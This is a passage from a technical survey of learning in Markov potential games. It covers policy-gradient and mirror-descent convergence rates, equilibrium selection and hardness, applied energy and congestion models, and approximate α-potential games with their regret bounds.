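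The same approach works with samples when the game has too many states to list. Ding and colleagues assume that each player's Q̄_i is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, whatever policies the players use, so the players estimate only the weights. With K samples per update, the estimation error adds a term of order K^(−1/3) to the gap, so K must be of order 1/ε³. Since the players need order 1/ε² updates, they need order 1/ε⁵ samples in total, which improves on 1/ε⁶ even when the states can be listed.

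Ding and colleagues also considered two players who do not know whether their interests agree or conflict. Ordinary gradient steps can diverge in a zero-sum game, so the researchers used a method with an intermediate gradient step and slowly changing value estimates. They proved that it finds approximate equilibria in both two-player teams and two-player zero-sum Markov games, though at a slower rate, of order 1/ε⁶ updates. Their proof does not cover Markov potential games in general.

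#### Multiplicative updates

A natural policy gradient update multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. The new probability of a_i in s is proportional to

π_i(a_i | s) · exp( η Q̄_i(s, a_i) ).

According to Ding and colleagues, Fox and co-authors showed in 2022 that this method converges in Markov potential games, but gave no rate of convergence. Alatur and colleagues (2024) placed it in a wider family called policy mirror descent. In every state, each player chooses the probabilities that maximise the average of Q̄_i, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Using the squared distance as the penalty gives the update of Ding and colleagues, while using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratios, gives the multiplicative update.

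The choice of penalty affects how the bound grows with the number of players. The table gives the order of the number of updates with exact values, leaving out powers of 1/(1 − γ). In the table, φ_max is the largest absolute value of the reward φ whose discounted sum is the potential. κ̃ is a version of κ that uses the most favourable reference distribution instead of the start distribution, and κ̃ never exceeds the number of states.

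| Method | Updates to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Independent policy gradient, Leonardos and colleagues | φ_max κ² S m A_max / ε² |
| Update without d(s), Ding and colleagues | φ_max min(κ, S)⁴ m A_max / ε² |
| The same update in teams, Ding and colleagues | κ̃ m A_max / ε² |
| Mirror descent, squared distance, Alatur and colleagues | φ_max² κ̃ (A_1 + … + A_m) / ε² |
| Mirror descent, Kullback–Leibler, Alatur and colleagues | φ_max² κ̃ √m / (c ε²) |

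For a fixed φ_max, the last bound grows only with the square root of the number of players, m, and does not depend on the number of actions. This is an advantage in a team with rewards between 0 and 1, where φ_max is at most 1 for any number of players. In other games, φ_max may grow with m. For example, if the players do not affect one another, φ is the sum of their rewards, and φ_max can equal m. The last bound then grows as m^2.5, whereas the first, which contains φ_max only once, grows as m².

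The multiplicative method also needs stronger assumptions. The constant c depends on the starting policies and may be small, because a tiny initial probability grows slowly when each update only multiplies it. Alatur and colleagues assume that every state occurs under every profile and that the stationary policies, those at which no player's slope points upwards, are isolated. The isolation assumption excludes the potential game with a zero-sum state, whose equilibria form a continuous range because the actions in s₀ affect neither player's total. Their result covers only exact values of Q̄_i, and they leave estimation from samples to later work.

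Sun, Liu and colleagues obtained a faster rate in 2023, of order 1/ε updates. Alatur and colleagues point out that this rate requires further assumptions and holds only after an unknown number of updates.

Work in 2026 has moved towards weaker assumptions about the game. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers players who only partially observe the state and whose states evolve separately, and Etesami covers games with an approximate potential.

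### Where the ascent ends

All these methods find an equilibrium, but the starting policies help determine which one. In the two-step dilemma with a bonus, player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and the slopes are −1 + 1.5q for p and −1 + 1.5p for q. If the players take small gradient steps, they reach mutual cooperation when p + q starts above 4/3 and mutual defection when it starts below. Two players who start by tossing fair coins end at mutual defection. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the players end at mutual defection with probability 7/9.

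The outcome fits the local shape of Φ, which has strict local maxima at the two deterministic equilibria and a saddle point at p = q = 2/3. The players approach the saddle point only if p + q is exactly 4/3, and any small error sends them to one of the deterministic equilibria. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether players from almost all starting policies reach a deterministic equilibrium in every Markov potential game.

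*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that gradient steps starting close enough to a strict equilibrium reach it exactly after a finite number of updates. The result holds for general discounted games in which every state occurs, whether or not they have a potential. It guarantees convergence from farther away when a player loses more by deviating. In the dilemma, a player who deviates alone loses more at mutual defection than at mutual cooperation, and far more starting policies lead to mutual defection.

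A single decision maker who adjusts the probabilities of joint actions would avoid the lower peaks. According to *Gradient play in stochastic games*, this method needs on the order of S(A_1 × … × A_m)/ε² updates and finds the best joint policy, whereas independent players need on the order of S(A_1 + … + A_m)/ε² and may stop at any equilibrium. In a team, the method with fewer updates may therefore leave the players with less reward. In other games, even the highest peak may be a poor outcome, as mutual defection is here.

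#### Exact equilibria

The bounds concern approximate equilibria, and exact ones can be much harder to find. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a deterministic equilibrium of a one-shot congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum and let one quickly find a better neighbour of a solution or confirm that it has none. The PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for them. One-shot congestion games are a special case of Markov potential games described by lists of resources, so finding a deterministic equilibrium of the latter is at least as hard.

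This does not contradict the guarantee for Nash-CA. A congestion game with a short description can have very large costs, and once they are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the smallest gain may be only 2^−50. An ε-Nash equilibrium is then certain to be exact only if ε is below 2^−50, which makes the limit of 4Φ_max/ε rounds enormous.

Finding an equilibrium remains difficult even if the players can randomise. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved in 2021 that, when the answer must be extremely precise, finding any equilibrium of a congestion game, randomised or not, is equivalent to finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops.

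#### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the bridge-and-tunnel example, the deterministic equilibrium has a total cost of 62 minutes and the best arrangement 58, a ratio of about 1.07. Each cost in this example is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the ratio is at most 2.5 in every one-shot congestion game with costs of this form.

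The bound also holds for Markov congestion games with such costs if actions do not affect transitions. An equilibrium then consists of a one-shot equilibrium in every state that occurs, so its cost in each of these states is at most 2.5 times the minimum. This argument fails when actions do affect transitions. Players can then stay in a costly state because leaving requires them to act together, as in the two-state team that Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated.

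A potential alone does not limit how bad an equilibrium can be, because even a team can have an equilibrium worth an arbitrarily small fraction of its best one. Any general bound must therefore use more information about the rewards and transitions. Leonardos and colleagues named the price of anarchy in Markov potential games as an open question in 2021, and little is known about it beyond special cases.

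## Approximate potentials and applied models, 2022 to 2026

Most of these convergence guarantees assume that the game has a potential, but Xin Guo and four co-authors argue in *Markov α-Potential Games* that few realistic games have been proven to be Markov potential games. It is also difficult to certify that a game is one or to construct its Φ, except in special cases such as shared rewards or transitions that the players cannot influence. Some applied researchers claim to have found such games, mainly in energy markets, and their claims depend on what the players may observe and respond to.

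### Energy markets

*Multi-Agent Learning via Markov Potential Games in Marketplaces for Distributed Energy Resources* (Narasimha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studies markets in which small producers sell electricity or consumers sell reductions in their demand. It gives two conditions for the discounted sum of the stage potentials to be a potential for the whole game.

One familiar condition is that every stage game has a potential and actions do not affect transitions. It holds in the paper's example, where two players face a prisoner's dilemma with probability 0.6 and a coordination game with probability 0.4 at each step, whatever they did before.

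The other condition, from Potters, Raghavan and Tijs, allows actions to affect transitions. Rewards must be separable, each the sum of a state part and an action part, and transitions must not depend on the current state. The action parts must form a potential game, and so must the players' expected state rewards at the next step. This condition is not sufficient if policies can respond to the state. The multi-stage dilemma discussed earlier is one counterexample, and the paper's own pollution model is another.

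In that model, two firms each earn 2 from clean production or 4 from dirty production. If either firm chooses dirty production, the next state is polluted, and each firm pays a tax of 4 in a polluted state. Consider two steps that start in the clean state. Firm 1 is always dirty at the second step and chooses only its first action. Firm 2 is clean at the first step and dirty at the second if the state is still clean, and chooses only what to do if it is polluted. The values V_1, V_2 are:

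| Firm 1's first action | Firm 2 is dirty if polluted | Firm 2 is clean if polluted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Dirty | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |

Suppose firm 1 starts clean and firm 2 plans to be dirty if the state is polluted. Firm 2 changes its plan and gains nothing, firm 1 turns dirty and loses 2, firm 2 changes back and gains 2, and firm 1 returns to clean production and gains 2. Both firms are back where they started, but the changes in payoff sum to 2 instead of 0, so the game has no exact potential. Firm 1 determines whether firm 2's plan for the polluted state matters, but the plan never affects firm 1. In the discounted game, the same kind of path sums to 2γ/(1 − γ). The condition would be sufficient if each firm had to behave the same way in both states.

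Narasimha and his co-authors simulated this model, and both firms learned to produce cleanly in both states. This is an equilibrium if γ is at least 1/2, since a firm that produces dirtily gains 2 now and loses 4γ at the next step. It is also an equilibrium for both firms to always produce dirtily, because neither can prevent pollution alone. The firms therefore learned the better of these two equilibria in a game without a potential.

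The paper applies the same condition to a market for demand reductions. But each provider's reward in that market includes its reduction multiplied by a term that depends on the state, so the reward is not the sum of a state part and an action part.

Huang and colleagues use safer assumptions in their 2025 model of electricity demand over a fixed number of steps. The price rises linearly with total demand, so the bills of any two users share a term proportional to the product of their demands, as with the competing firms in the earlier example. This gives every stage game a potential. Renewable output also affects the price, but it follows a random process that users cannot influence.

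Each user also has a battery, whose level does depend on that user's actions. Huang and colleagues therefore construct a smaller game in which the only state is renewable output and users choose only how much to buy. In this game, actions do not affect transitions, so it is a Markov potential game. They use its deterministic equilibrium to construct one for the original game. In the constructed equilibrium, users consume everything they hold at every step. They applied the method to 50 users over seven steps, whereas earlier studies typically had no more than five users.

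Huang and colleagues assume that users respond only to renewable output and their own batteries. Under this assumption, the original game also has a potential, for the same reason as in the shared radio channel. It generally would not have one if users could see one another's batteries.

### Allowing an error

*Markov α-Potential Games* replaces the exact equation with a bound on the error. For every start state, every player, every two policies of that player and every choice of policies by the others, it requires

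| [ V_i(π_i, π_−i, s) − V_i(π′_i, π_−i, s) ] − [ Φ_s(π_i, π_−i) − Φ_s(π′_i, π_−i) ] | ≤ α.

The paper defines a game's α as the smallest error that any Φ in a certain family can achieve, and calls a Φ with that error an α-potential function. Other papers use the term for any Φ whose error is at most α.

Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a finite α. For the constant function Φ = 0, the error for each change in value is the size of that change. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/(1 − γ), or H in an episodic game. To show that some function achieves the smallest error, the paper considers only functions that share a common bound and a common limit on how much they change when policies change slightly. Any sequence of such functions has a convergent subsequence, so if the errors in a sequence approach the smallest possible error, the limit of that subsequence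 achieves it.

If α = 0, the inequality is the definition of an exact potential. Conversely, an exact potential belongs to the family because its changes are sums of changes in the players' values, which are bounded and vary smoothly with the policies.

A profile that maximises Φ is an α-Nash equilibrium, because no deviation can raise Φ and the deviating player's gain exceeds the change in Φ by at most α. If the profile is only within ε of the maximum, a player can gain at most α + ε by deviating.

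A single profile must maximise Φ_s for every s to be an equilibrium from every start state. Such a profile may not exist for an arbitrary family of functions Φ_s, but it does exist, as in the exact case, if Φ_s is a discounted sum of some φ(s, a). In an episodic game with a fixed start state, the profile only needs to maximise Φ from that state.

The guarantee is trivial when α is as large as the most any player could gain by deviating. A closed path gives a lower bound on α. The changes in Φ along the path sum to zero, so if the players' gains sum to C over k moves, at least one move has an error of |C|/k or more. In the two-step XOR game, the gains around the path of four moves sum to −8, so α is at least 2. The function Φ = 0 has an error of at most 2, because no player's value varies by more than that. Hence α is exactly 2, and the guarantee is trivial because every profile of this game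 is a 2-Nash equilibrium.

### Perturbed teams

In a perturbed Markov team, player i receives r(s, a) + ξ_i(s, a). The first term is a common reward, and the second is a private one of absolute value at most β. *Markov α-Potential Games* takes the team's value, the expected discounted sum of r, as Φ and proves that

α ≤ 2β / (1 − γ)².

The bound is proportional to the size of the private rewards and is zero for an exact team. It grows quickly with γ because the proof propagates the error through the Bellman equations and separately bounds the effect of changed transitions.

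A more direct argument removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the published bound. The difference V_i − Φ is the expected discounted sum of ξ_i and lies between −β/(1 − γ) and β/(1 − γ), so a deviation can change it by at most 2β/(1 − γ), or 2βH in an episodic game. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the published bound is 2,000 and the direct bound is 20. If each player's total reward per step is between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so only the direct bound is informative.

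A small example shows the effect a private reward can have. Two players each choose one of two workshops at the first step and receive no reward. At the second step they make no choice, and each receives a common reward of 1 if they chose the same workshop and 0.95 otherwise. Player 1 also receives a private reward of 0.1 if they chose different workshops, and player 2 receives a private reward of 0.1 if they chose the same one.

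| First-step choices | Φ | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same workshop | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Different workshops | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Player 1 gains 0.05 by leaving a shared workshop, and player 2 gains 0.15 by following. If they do this twice, they return to their starting choices after four moves, and their gains sum to 0.4. The game therefore has no exact potential, and α is at least 0.4/4 = 0.1. Using the team's value as the potential Φ achieves this minimum, since V_1 − Φ and V_2 − Φ each vary only between 0 and 0.1. The general bound 2βH is 0.4, four times the true α.

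Sharing a workshop is an equilibrium until the private rewards are added. The game then has no deterministic equilibrium, because player 1 always wants to separate and player 2 always wants to meet. But sharing a workshop still maximises Φ, and no player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating from it, which is player 1's gain. A game can therefore have a nearly stable deterministic profile even when it has no exactly stable one.

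### Markov congestion games

In a Markov congestion game, every stage game is a congestion game, and the next state depends on how heavily the players use each resource. *Markov α-Potential Games* gives each of the m players a weight of 1/m, so that w_e is the share of players who use resource e. A player who uses e receives c_e(s, w_e)/m from it. The transition probabilities must not react too sharply to use:

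| P(s′ | s, w) − P(s′ | s, w′) | ≤ ζ Σ_e | w_e − w′_e |.

If Ψ is the expected discounted sum of Rosenthal's potential, also divided by m, and Ψ_max is its largest value, then a game with S states and F resources satisfies

α ≤ 2 ζ γ S F Ψ_max / ( m(1 − γ) ).

The number ζ measures how strongly use affects the next state. If ζ = 0, the players cannot influence transitions and Ψ is an exact potential. The factor F allows for a player who changes many resources at once, and S adds up the effects on the probabilities of all the next states. The factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for the later steps that a changed state affects. Dividing by m reflects that one player among many barely changes the shares.

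The bound seems to improve as the number of players grows, but each player's rewards also shrink in proportion to 1/m. Suppose that all players have the same options and that a resource's reward does not depend on use. Then Ψ is the sum of the players' values, and Ψ_max is m times the highest value one player can have. Relative to that highest value, the bound is 2ζγSF/(1 − γ), which does not depend on m. With two roads, two states and γ = 0.9, this is 72ζ. The bound is then informative only if moving all the traffic from one road to the other changes no transition probability by more than about 3 percentage points.

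### Computing a bound on α

These bounds use one particular Φ, and another might fit better. *Markov α-Potential Games* therefore also searches for a good one, among functions that are expected discounted sums of some φ(s, a). Let N_s(s′, a; π) be the expected discounted number of times that play from s reaches state s′ and the players choose a there. The problem is to choose the numbers φ(s′, a) and an error y so that y is as small as possible and

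| Σ_{s′,a} [ N_s(s′, a; π_i, π_−i) − N_s(s′, a; π′_i, π_−i) ] · [ φ(s′, a) − r_i(s′, a) ] | ≤ y

for every start state, player, pair of policies and choice of policies by the others. The size of φ must also stay within a fixed limit.

For any given policies, the counts N_s are constants that can be computed with Bellman equations, so each constraint is linear in φ and y. The problem is a semi-infinite linear programme, with finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each combination of randomised policies. Its optimal y is an upper bound on α because the search covers only functions of one form. Maximising the resulting Φ gives a y-Nash equilibrium.

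A computer can impose only finitely many constraints at a time. Leaving some out can lower y but not raise it, so a numerical answer may understate the error unless the method also checks for violated constraints. Episodic games avoid this difficulty because, as with exact potentials, checking deterministic policies is enough. The problem is then an ordinary linear programme, though usually still too large to solve.

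The paper solved the semi-infinite programme for a perturbed team of three players with β = 0.1. As γ rose, the computed α grew much more slowly than the published bound. The direct argument above also suggests slower growth.

### Nash regret

With an approximate potential, a step that raises a player's value may lower Φ by up to α, so the players may keep moving without settling at an equilibrium. *Markov α-Potential Games* measures their progress by Nash regret, which is the average over T updates of the largest gain any player could still make by changing only their own policy. If the Nash regret is at most ε, at least one of the T policy profiles is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

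For the policy gradient update of Ding and colleagues, one form of the bound is of order

√( m A_max min(κ, S)⁴ / (1 − γ)⁶ ) · √( C/T + m²α ),

where κ is the mismatch coefficient and C is the range of Φ. As T grows, C/T vanishes and m²α remains. The regret bound then shrinks only with the square root of α, although a maximiser of Φ is an α-Nash equilibrium. The remainder can be large even for a tiny α. With two players, two actions each, κ = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.0001, it is 40 before constant factors, while no player with rewards between 0 and 1 can gain more than 10.

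The paper also proposes sequential maximum improvement. For each state, every player calculates a smoothed best response, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q̃_i/τ). Q̃_i is the action's expected total reward with a bonus for randomising, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. Only one player then changes policy, and only in the state where the improvement is largest. This method uses a one-step best response, whereas Nash-CA requires a complete best response over all states and steps.

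The players have to coordinate to find the largest improvement, but the part of the bound that remains for large T grows with m^(3/4) rather than m^(3/2). For small α, this part shrinks only with the fourth root of α.

#### Two experiments

The first experiment uses a variant of the game with eight players and four facilities. Each facility becomes congested and recovers separately, at the same thresholds as before, so there are 16 states. Congestion lowers each user's reward there by 100. With γ = 0.99, both methods led to sensible behaviour. When only the best facility was congested, two players stayed there, few enough for it to recover, and four used the second best.

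In the second experiment, 16 players vote on a project. Every player receives a reward of 1 if at least half approve, and each also has private rewards and costs. Enthusiasm for the project is either high or low. High enthusiasm stays high if more than four players approve, and low enthusiasm becomes high if at least half approve. Almost everyone learned to approve when enthusiasm was high, and at least half approved when it was low. The gradient method settled faster than sequential maximum improvement in this game, but slower in the congestion game.

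The theoretical bounds explain little of this success. In the congestion game, one player's move can change a transition probability from 0 to 1, so ζ is at least 4 and the bound on α is more than 6,000 times Ψ_max. In the voting game, the nominal perturbation is 0.1, but the private-reward formula multiplies it by up to 10, so one player's private reward can equal the common reward. The paper acknowledges that its regret bounds are loose and reports a wide gap between them and the measured regret in perturbed teams.

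### Congestion and traffic in 2026

In September 2026 Etesami obtained regret bounds for players who observe the state and their own costs but not one another's actions. If they keep their policies fixed while collecting samples, the bound over T steps scales as T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and fixed error terms. If they update after every step of uninterrupted play, it scales as T^(−2/15). Halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and about 181 times as many in the second. Neither bound contains a mismatch coefficient.

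Etesami also obtained sharper bounds for games whose approximate potential is a discounted sum of some function φ(s, a), the form that the semi-infinite programme uses. α enters these bounds as a single added term, without the square root or the large multipliers. He applied his results to congestion games in which each resource has its own independently evolving state, as when players send jobs to machines whose condition changes at random.

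Liu and colleagues published their work on large populations of travellers in November 2026. In their definition, a Markov population potential game has a function Φ(x) of the flows with

∂Φ/∂x_t(s, a) = γ^t Q_t(s, a, x),

where x_t(s, a) is the flow that takes action a in state s at step t, and Q_t is a traveller's expected reward from doing so and following the common policy afterwards. No single traveller can noticeably change Φ, so the definition compares its slope with the value of an action. At any point where no small permitted change in the policy raises Φ to first order, every action in use has the highest value available, and the flows form an equilibrium.

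The earlier conditions on how flows affect rewards and transitions guarantee that such a Φ exists. If traffic also has no effect on transition probabilities and rewards strictly fall as flows rise, Φ has a single peak and the equilibrium flows are unique.

When only the reward condition holds, maximising the same function gives only a weak form of approximate equilibrium, in which any two actions that travellers use in the same state differ in value by at most ε. The definition does not compare these actions with unused ones, so if the travellers in each state all take the same action, they satisfy it with ε = 0, however poor that action is.

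Liu and colleagues bound ε before solving the problem. Over H steps, it is at most the range of the immediate rewards multiplied by the smaller of

Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} (γθ)^k and Σ_{k=1}^{H−1} γ^k [ (θ + S L)^k − θ^k ].

Here θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of state and action can change the probabilities of the next state. L limits how strongly a change in a flow affects a transition probability. If L = 0, the second sum and ε are zero. With two states, θ = 0.5, L = 0.1 and no discounting, the smaller sum is 0.2 for two steps, 0.44 for three and about 1.24 for ten, so the bound is most useful for short journeys.

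### Continuous time and many players

Other work extends approximate potentials to games in which players act continuously and random noise affects the state. In *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Hao and Shi (2026) bound α by the largest total difference between the mixed second derivatives of the players' costs. This bound generalises the calculus version of the four-cycle test. For open-loop policies, they reduce minimising the potential to a standard control problem with a larger state.

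*Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (Guo, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies games in which each player controls only their own state, but costs depend on everyone's states and actions. It bounds α in terms of the differences between the players' cost functions. As the number of players grows, the potential divided by that number approaches the objective of a control problem for a whole population. If α also tends to zero, that objective is an exact potential for the limiting game. In one of the paper's examples, the finite games have no exact potential but the limiting game does.

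In *Closed-loop α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games via a BSDE Approach*, Li and Zhang (2026) consider a game in which players affect one another only through population averages. With open-loop policies, α is at most a constant divided by the number of players. With closed-loop policies, players respond to the state, so a deviation that changes the state also changes the other players' actions, and their bound on α need not approach zero as the number of players grows.
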